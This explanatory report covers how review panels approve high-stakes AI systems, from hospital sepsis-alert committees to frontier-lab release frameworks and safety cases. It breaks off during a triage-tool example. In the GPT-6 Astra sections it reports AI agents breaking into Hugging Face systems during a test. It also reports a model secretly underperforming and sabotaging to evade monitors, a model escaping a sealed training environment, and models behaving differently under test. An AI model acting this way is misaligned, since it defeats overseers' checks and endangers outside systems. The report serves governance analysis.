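# How review panels decide whether high-stakes AI systems may be deployed

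## What pre-deployment review is and which bodies carry it out

In pre-deployment review, a group examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone uses it, and either decides whether to allow its use or advises the person who decides. The system may be a public chatbot, a program that helps police plan patrols, or software that warns nurses about a patient. Deployment covers both release to customers and the public and use inside the organisation that built the system. The developer is the team or company that built the system and asks for approval, and the review panel is the committee, council or board that examines it. A panel can answer yes, no, or yes with conditions, such as a trial on one hospital ward or a second review after six months.

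Many organisations now have such a panel, under various names. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of working practices for AI developers, lists the ethics committee, which sets decision procedures and then approves and monitors projects. It gives Sony and Adobe as examples. Few studies have examined AI panels directly, and researchers know far more about the older committees that judge new drugs, research grants, government contracts and space launches.

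### A sepsis warning, from request to follow-up

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills many hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have a use for software that reads electronic health records and alerts staff to possible cases. Predictive tools of this general type are common. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' outcomes or risks.

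The request usually comes from the people who would use the tool. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* recounts that frontline clinicians at Duke Health in North Carolina proposed a project on early sepsis detection in October 2015, and that the hospital group planned a pilot at its main hospital before any extension to two others. At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, a request goes to a standing committee on clinical AI. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes the committee's procedure, which has been used for a severe-sepsis tool, among others. The person making the request answers the basic questions on an intake form. If the committee thinks the request is worth pursuing, it sets up a sub-committee for that tool, with the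 clinicians, data scientists, IT staff and ethicists the subject needs. The sub-committee fills in the rest of the form, which must be complete before the tool can be approved.

Most of the work in a review is assessing evidence. UW Health's rules call for tests on the hospital's own patient data, whoever built the model, because a model can perform worse at a given hospital than its reported results suggest. This happened with the best-known sepsis tool. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of health-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). According to *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device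 software*, the reported values were 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers at one academic hospital measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis there while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But when the researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, with the lowest share at the University of Michigan. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital like Michigan that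 copied Emory's setting would miss more cases than it expected.

A hospital can test alarm software on its own patients without exposing them to the alarms. In "silent" mode, the software computes scores that the clinical team never sees, and analysts later compare them with patient outcomes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a test of this kind. Epic suggested an alarm threshold of 25 for the first evaluation, and each health system then chooses its own based on local results. At Duke, silent evaluation is one of the four phases that every clinical algorithm goes through, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*.

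The panel then has to settle questions that the statistics leave open, such as who will respond to alerts overnight and how many false alarms nurses will tolerate before they start ignoring them. Duke's earlier warning systems had worn staff out with alerts and had not improved patient outcomes. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to plan for false positives and to silence repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first. A model can also be accurate and still do no good if doctors had already spotted the illness or nobody acts on the alert. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis tools therefore suggests, among other measures, dividing the rate of the bad outcome among patients whose care involves the model by the rate among other patients. A panel that meets before deployment will rarely have that ratio, because calculating it requires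 data from a trial or a pilot.

By August 2022, UW Health's committee had overseen ten deployments, including new versions of existing tools, and one refusal, across nine applications. Liao and colleagues helped run the process they describe. The single refusal could mean that reviewers were lenient or that weak proposals were fixed early through a form and a sub-committee, but the counts alone don't show which.

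After approval, the sub-committee for each tool keeps meeting to check the tool's performance, and it can replace a model with a better one or retire it. UW Health retired two models, one of which predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. The hospital no longer needed it after raising its regular staffing. Duke's oversight group, which reviews, approves and manages models for patient care, works in the same way, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* (2022). The group was monitoring 52 algorithms at the time. Such committees can review only the tools they know about, and Liao and colleagues concede that they may miss a vendor's AI when it is part of a larger product that is not sold as an algorithm.

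### The kinds of body and their powers

A review body may have advisory power, approval power or a veto. A body with advisory power recommends a decision that someone else may reject. A project normally needs the consent of a body with approval power, though that body's superiors may be able to overrule it. A body with a veto can stop a deployment regardless of what others want.

Inside AI companies, the typical panel is a safety group of senior staff. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and may accept or reject their recommendation on a new model. The board's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors chosen by the board, ranks above the group. Since September 2024, the committee has had formal authority, together with the full board, to delay a release.

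Hospitals, banks and public agencies that build or buy AI tend to use an algorithm review board, an internal committee that examines algorithms before and sometimes after deployment. UW Health gave its committee approval power, but the Mayo Clinic's board, established in 2022, only makes recommendations, as Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions*. Most of the Mayo board's voting members are practising physicians. The board judges how risky software is, whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would count it as a medical device, and what controls the developer should add. Most proposals go through a fast track, in which the team prepares for a few hours and regulatory experts do a 30-minute review. A tool that may fall under the FDA's quality rules gets a full review, which takes about two weeks and includes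 at least one board meeting.

The FDA has its own panels, including the Digital Health Advisory Committee, which first met in November 2024. The agency appoints outside experts to the committee to advise it, but makes the decisions itself.

In policing, the best-known British example is the ethics committee of West Midlands Police. The force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019 to advise them on data-science projects, and the chief constable can go ahead against its advice. Companies that sell to the police can also create such boards, as Axon, the maker of the Taser, did. Axon's board of directors appointed the ethics board's first members directly, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). The ethics board had eleven members, held two official meetings a year and had no power to bind the company.

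Under the European Union's AI Act, private certification firms, known as notified bodies, can keep some AI systems off the market by refusing them a certificate. A national authority designates these firms, and the developer chooses one and pays it. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, already does this work for medical devices under other EU law. The AI Act requires an outside certificate for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, but for most other uses on its high-risk list the developer carries out the assessment itself.

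Buyers also carry out reviews. In large US defence purchases, an official called the source selection authority appoints the chair of an evaluation board, whose members score the rival bids. The official then picks the winner. The board only advises, but the official works largely from its findings, so their wording greatly influences the decision.

### Why research ethics committees do not fill the role

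Universities and hospitals have had ethics review committees for decades. In the United States, such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and Loufek and colleagues describe its task as reviewing and monitoring research on human patients to protect their rights and welfare. An algorithm that a hospital builds and then uses in everyday care is not research in this sense, and Mayo set up its board specifically to cover such algorithms. UW Health divides the work in the same way, with the IRB reviewing AI in research studies and the AI committee reviewing AI in patient care.

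The study of Epic's second sepsis model illustrates this division. The IRB at each of the four health systems approved the study and waived patient consent, because the researchers were reusing existing records at minimal risk. The IRBs ruled only on the analysis of those records. The hospitals themselves had already decided to turn on the model, which was sending alerts to clinicians.

Practitioners agree that IRBs fall short. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, and none of them thought an IRB sufficient for the job. Six gave reasons. IRBs deal only with research and are little known in industry; data projects are often exempt from their review; they do not follow a system through years of use; their principles are North American;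 and staff resent them as an obstacle. The first three reasons seem to me-

rit the most weight, since they follow from what an IRB is for. The complaint about obstruction would attach to almost any reviewer, and seven of the interviewees named added bureaucracy as a problem for AI governance in general.

### The first close look at algorithm review boards

The same interviews are the main source on how algorithm review boards work from day to day. The three researchers work at RTI International, a non-profit institute whose press release, *New study provides insights into ethical implementation of AI*, presents the interviews as the first detailed findings on such boards in practice. Between July and September 2023, Hadley and colleagues approached 35 people and interviewed 17. Eight worked at an organisation with such a board, although none of the boards was called an algorithm review board.

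| Sector | Members | Meetings | Decision | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and non-profit representatives | Quarterly | No decision power | Not specified |
| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical member | As releases require | No decision power | Still to be chosen |
| Health | One third from leadership | As releases require | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before deployment |
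| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Monthly | Unanimous vote | Still to be chosen |
| Health | Regulatory expert, biostatistician, operational leader, others as needed | Monthly, with written reviews between | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
| Health | Clinicians | In writing | No decision power | Not specified |
| Finance | Model risk officers, data scientists as needed | In writing | Consensus | Number of overdue findings |
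| Finance | Model risk officers, data scientists as needed | In writing | Consensus | No public failures |

Three of the eight boards could not stop a deployment. The five that could were all in health or finance, where staff have long been used to regulators. Both finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed every model, while the sixth board in the table reviewed a tool only when its developers asked. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee complained that volunteers were slow because the board came second to their main job. One finance firm could approve a low-risk model almost at once and a complex one in two weeks to a month, whereas one health organisation needed more than a year for tools tied into electronic health records.

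The last column is the weakest. Several boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, but no interviewee could name a level that would count as success. These counts measure how busy a board is rather than whether it stops bad systems, and an absence of public failures may owe as much to luck as to the board. Staff who cannot prove their worth are easy to dismiss when money is short, and 13 of the 17 interviewees named the tension between profit and responsible AI as a challenge.

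Hadley and colleagues show that boards with the same job can differ in nearly every respect, but they chose their interviewees for variety and do not claim that the results hold for organisations at large. Each board is described by a single technical employee, who may not have known what happened higher up. Four boards in health and two in finance are too few to compare sectors, let alone decision rules. The interviews also predate most current AI rules.

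### How common boards are, and how to set one up

Most recent counts come from American health care. By 2024, most US hospitals that used predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, 70% of health-system finance chiefs reported some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. A "process" may be only a written policy, so the share with a review panel is probably lower. UPMC Enterprises (2026), the commercial arm of a Pittsburgh hospital group, found that 92% of health systems test outside vendors' AI before deployment, but the tests ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks. Some form of review has become normal in this sector, but it is unclear how much of it resembles the sepsis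 case at UW Health. Even less is known about review at banks, technology firms and police forces.

Schuett and colleagues describe five main choices in designing an AI ethics board: what it is responsible for, whether it sits inside or outside the company, who its members are, how it makes decisions and how binding they are, and what money and information it gets. These choices involve trade-offs. Employees on an internal board know the company and can gather information informally, but management can dissolve the board or punish its members. An external board is more independent and can bind the company by contract, but it sees mostly what the company chooses to show it, and few companies will agree to such an arrangement. Funding can give the company influence over the board, which is why Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance. If a vote requires too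 many members to be present or too large a majority, the board may be unable to act. Schuett and colleagues reason from examples and do not test which designs reduce harm. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not the release of AI systems.

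## How AI companies decide whether to release a frontier model

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The companies that build them mostly review them in-house. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, a safety group considers the results, and senior managers decide. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its procedure in enough detail to follow from the first test to the final decision. In September 2026 it released a model that had reached the highest danger level in its own rules, so readers can compare the procedure with what the company did.

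### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, sets out the company's rules for deciding whether to release a frontier model. The rules cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The review considers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model could pass this review and still be biased or give bad medical advice, since those problems fall outside the framework.

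OpenAI defines two capability thresholds in advance for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A Critical model creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. In AI research, that could mean producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. High models need safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access, before OpenAI deploys them. Critical models also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release them.

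OpenAI first determines whether the framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees use them. A change to an existing model can also trigger a new review, for instance if OpenAI decides to let customers retrain it. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in unclear cases.

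OpenAI then runs automated tests. For each one, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

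The test results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The group also considers how good the tests were, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold. This discretion means the group can correct for a bad test, but it can also explain away an inconvenient result.

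A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk that remains with them in place. OpenAI separates misuse by people from harm that a model causes by itself. For misuse, the report might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that might act against its developer's wishes, the report might argue that the model can't carry out a long task alone, or that human and automated overseers would stop it.

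After reading both reports, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no probability to that phrase, so two careful reviewers could read the same report and reach opposite verdicts while following the rules. The group is also supposed to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which inclines it slightly towards recommending release.

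Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk. The same leadership picks the advisory group's chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs, so members who disagree apparently can't outvote the chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". This prevents a slow group from blocking a release by failing to report, but it also allows leadership to go ahead before the company's own safety experts have finished.

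The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". On paper, this is the only check on the leadership that the leadership doesn't control. To use it in time, the directors have to learn of a problem before release or soon after, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it.

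Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary and can report suspected breaches. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish its reasoning, with redactions where it considers them necessary.

### Revisions in 2026

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and it adds manipulation of the public and loss of human control over a model.

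Under the new rulebook, OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. This document draws on recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for the company's models in the EU, oversees these risks for EU purposes. The rulebook refers back to Appendix B for further detail on who decides, so the decision-makers have not changed.

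A later OpenAI post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes the process more loosely. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas Appendix B makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment that the framework covers.

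The difference may be harmless. A company that reviews models at several stages makes many more determinations than releases, and could reasonably send only the important ones to a senior panel. But the wording is also consistent with the panel having become optional. OpenAI could clear this up by stating which determinations must go to the panel.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, OpenAI committed to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described this as a rewrite. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices, which include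 safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten rules by late November 2026, so the April 2025 text is still the one to judge its decisions by.

### How other companies divide the decision

OpenAI borrowed part of its procedure from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and notes that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust influences individual releases only indirectly, through its power to elect a majority of the directors. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect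 in February 2026, reorganised it around regular Risk Reports and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reached a warning level needed a response plan, which councils inside Google, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, would review and approve. Meta's framework of the same month gave the release decision to a leadership team, which could approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put more weight on numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model could be deployed only if it answered dishonestly less than half the time on one benchmark, and individual "risk owners" would manage particular dangers.

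| Company and date of rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Board of directors |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who write the two reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified; board and Trust are told |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not specified | Internal councils, for the response plan | Not specified |
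| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

A blank in the last column means that the company had not publicly committed to using its board's power to overrule managers on releases, though the board could normally still do so. The rules gave no outside body a veto in any of the five cases.

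SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It drew 65 criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from steps that at least one competitor had already taken. The grades cover only the written frameworks, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its grade suggests.

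Two of the most common gaps were the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk and the lack of a defined capability level at which development would pause. OpenAI's 2026 revision does little to close the first gap. The figure of 50 deaths in OpenAI's rulebook sets how large a disaster must be to count, but not what probability of one the company will accept. OpenAI already had a written rule addressing the second gap, and in 2026 one of its models reached the level at which that rule applied.

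### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical in this field if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's previous models had reached no higher than High.

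OpenAI responded by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training, and said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

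Some of the delay instead came from an incident in July, when agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this form of training, a model tries out actions and developers reward the good ones. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computers.

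The new monitoring software inspected the model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

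On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

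This evidence supports the designation but doesn't quite match the definition. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's examples were one browser and one operating system. Calling the model Critical was the cautious choice, and it follows OpenAI's stated practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

In the same post, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also set up decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task, as had happened at Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

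The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason, and training for one kind of misconduct may not carry over to others. Six days after release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's tests and safeguards. In the revision, OpenAI explained how the decoy test related to training and warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

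OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. Ordinary users got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this version's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

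OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, a finding that counted against the decision to release it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that the model did this under instruction and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the company was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence. Undetected underperformance could also distort the capability tests. It could hardly affect the cyber rating, which was already at the top level, but a model that hid its abilities in biology or AI research could be rated too low.

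OpenAI attributed its conclusions to "we" throughout its posts of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September. It did not say in any of them what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the board's committee had reviewed the release.

### Did the rule to halt development bind the company?

For a Critical cyber model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and its example safeguards and listed security practices are for High models. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level first.

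Some development of Astra continued. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some of the model's training and evaluation met the new security requirements, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. OpenAI later said that after the two-week pause it worked on a smaller scale under stricter controls. The large run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August, before the company announced the Critical designation.

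OpenAI can defend this under its own wording. The rule ends the halt once the company has specified the required safeguards, and it doesn't require OpenAI to publish them or complete a new edition of the framework. The company announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning and paused the work that fell short of them. On this reading, the halt applied to each job until that job was secure. In the system card, OpenAI similarly describes the obligation as a duty to have safeguards even for internal use. The delays were also expensive, and OpenAI would have had little reason to accept them if it didn't take the rule seriously.

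OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result within a few weeks. The closest thing to a public Critical standard is a passage in the company's 1 September post, which requires safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from misusing the model and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The passage sets no minimum refusal rate or maximum time for stopping an attack, and OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra had passed. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI set the standard before it had the evidence or fitted the standard to the evidence.

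When the framework came out in 2025, the blogger ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it clearly better than the previous version but objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. For that reason, ailabwatch wrote, the document "isn't much of a commitment". The handling of Astra supports this criticism, because the dispute over whether OpenAI kept its rule is about how sure the company had to be.

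In November 2026, California made a broader accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit's claims concern the company's general conduct rather than the decision on Astra. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models from within, although thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complains that none will check whether the company follows its own commitments.

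Public evidence suggests that the rule slowed OpenAI down and gave it a reason to pause work it would otherwise have continued, but the company still made the decision. A rule that took the decision away from the company would need a standard set in advance, and probably someone other than the developer to judge when the model had met it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had held the model back, and gave this as an example of taking more time when a model doesn't yet meet its safety standards.

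On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. The report that GPT-6.1 Astra's release had been shelved appeared during that stoppage. It is unclear whether the incident influenced the decision or whether the test results alone would have been enough.

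It is also unclear who made the decision. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate would have made it after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. But the November post also describes earlier reviews, so the model may have failed one of those and never reached the group as a candidate for release. The team that built it could also have withdrawn it, or the board's committee could have intervened. The answer matters because a refusal by the leadership on the group's advice would be evidence that the advice influences decisions even when a launch is already planned, whereas a withdrawal by the developers would reveal little about the group.

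The grounds for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra are uncertain too. The thresholds in the 2025 framework measure a model's capabilities, but the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. Under the framework, a Safeguards Report may argue that a model behaves well, but no score is required. OpenAI had been demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour since August, so the model may have failed an unpublished internal standard. Without knowing that standard, outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to meeting it, or what would have to change before OpenAI released it.

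## What a panel is shown, and how the presentation affects its judgement

Members of a review panel rarely spend much time with the AI system itself. They read a file about it and listen to a presentation, and both usually come from people who want the system approved. Files differ a good deal between a hospital and a frontier AI company, but most of what a panel receives falls into six categories.

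| Item | Who usually prepares it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake form | The person who wants the tool | Purpose, users, data needed | Whether the tool works |
| Test results | The developer or the buyer's analysts | Performance on the chosen cases | Behaviour in situations nobody thought to test |
| Red-team findings | People assigned to attack the system | That a particular attack works | That no other attack would |
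| Impact assessment | The team that will run the system | Who could suffer harm, and how | How often the harm will happen |
| Draft system card | The developer | The developer's account of tests, safeguards and residual risk | What the developer left out |
| Live presentation | The developer or the person who wants the tool | How well the presenter can answer questions | Problems that nobody asks about |

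Red teams test a system by attacking it, for instance by trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the result depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

Good test results leave a similar doubt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees began to use it, even after the usual pre-deployment tests. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before it restored limited use. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as with Astra's decoy tests, which makes a good result weaker evidence.

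The result of an impact assessment depends heavily on who fills it in. Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate administrative decisions. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions lowers its risk score by 15%. Since the department describes its own precautions, it has some influence over how much scrutiny it faces.

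### Mount Sinai's AI Review Board

Mount Sinai Health System, a hospital group in New York, makes one person responsible for each AI tool before and after approval. Under its *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025), anyone who wants a tool becomes its sponsor and must present it to the relevant committee, which is the AI Review Board for tools used in patient care or billing. The sponsor must be able to explain in writing, in simple terms, what the model does, how it works and what benefit it should bring. The board must also consider how the tool limits bias and what the hospital will do about any bias that remains.

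The board approves a tool for one intended use. A second use or a material change to the tool needs its own review. This stops a sponsor from getting approval for a harmless use and then using the same software for a riskier one.

During a tool's first 24 months in patient care, the sponsor and the head of the department must review its performance at least every quarter and report to the board. The board can therefore compare the original promises with at least eight rounds of results. After that, it can allow up to a year between reviews. The sponsor's role weakens this check, because the sponsor wanted the tool and also keeps the benchmarks and helps write the reports. The policy sets no minimum level of performance. However, other staff can report problems, and a committee can suspend a tool while it investigates.

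### How a safety case works

A panel that receives six separate documents has to work out for itself whether they together show that the system is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to set out the argument that it is. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

A safety case starts with a top claim, which specifies the system, the setting and the standard of safety. The top claim rests on sub-claims that should together make it true, and each sub-claim rests on evidence, such as a test or a maintenance record. Safety engineers call an objection a defeater if it would overturn a claim. A reviewer can argue that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but supports something narrower.

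*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make about an advanced AI system. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would stop it from causing one, or that it is capable of causing one but trustworthy enough not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how researchers in that field have built safety cases so far, and argues for rethinking the foundations of that work.

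### Breaking a safety case for a triage tool

Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads emergency patients' vital signs and arrival notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A nurse confirms or changes every suggestion. The developer's top claim is that staff using the tool will be no more likely than they are today to rate a critically ill adult as non-urgent.

The developer offers three sub-claims, illustrated here with invented figures. First, the tool makes fewer of these mistakes than nurses do. Among 400 past patients who turned out to be critically ill, it rated 12 as non-urgent (3%), while nurses rated 16 that way (4%). Second, nurses will correct most of the tool's mistakes, since they caught two thirds of them in a simulation. Third, a monthly audit will reveal any decline. If nurses miss one third of the tool's mistakes, the combined error rate is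 3% × 1/3 = 1%, a quarter of today's 4%.

The top claim covers every adult, so a reviewer asks for the figures by patient group.

| Critically ill patients | Number | Tool's mistakes | Nurses' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed an interpreter | 40 | 8 (20%) | 2 (5%) |
| Did not need one | 360 | 4 (1%) | 14 (4%) |
| All | 400 | 12 (3%) | 16 (4%) |

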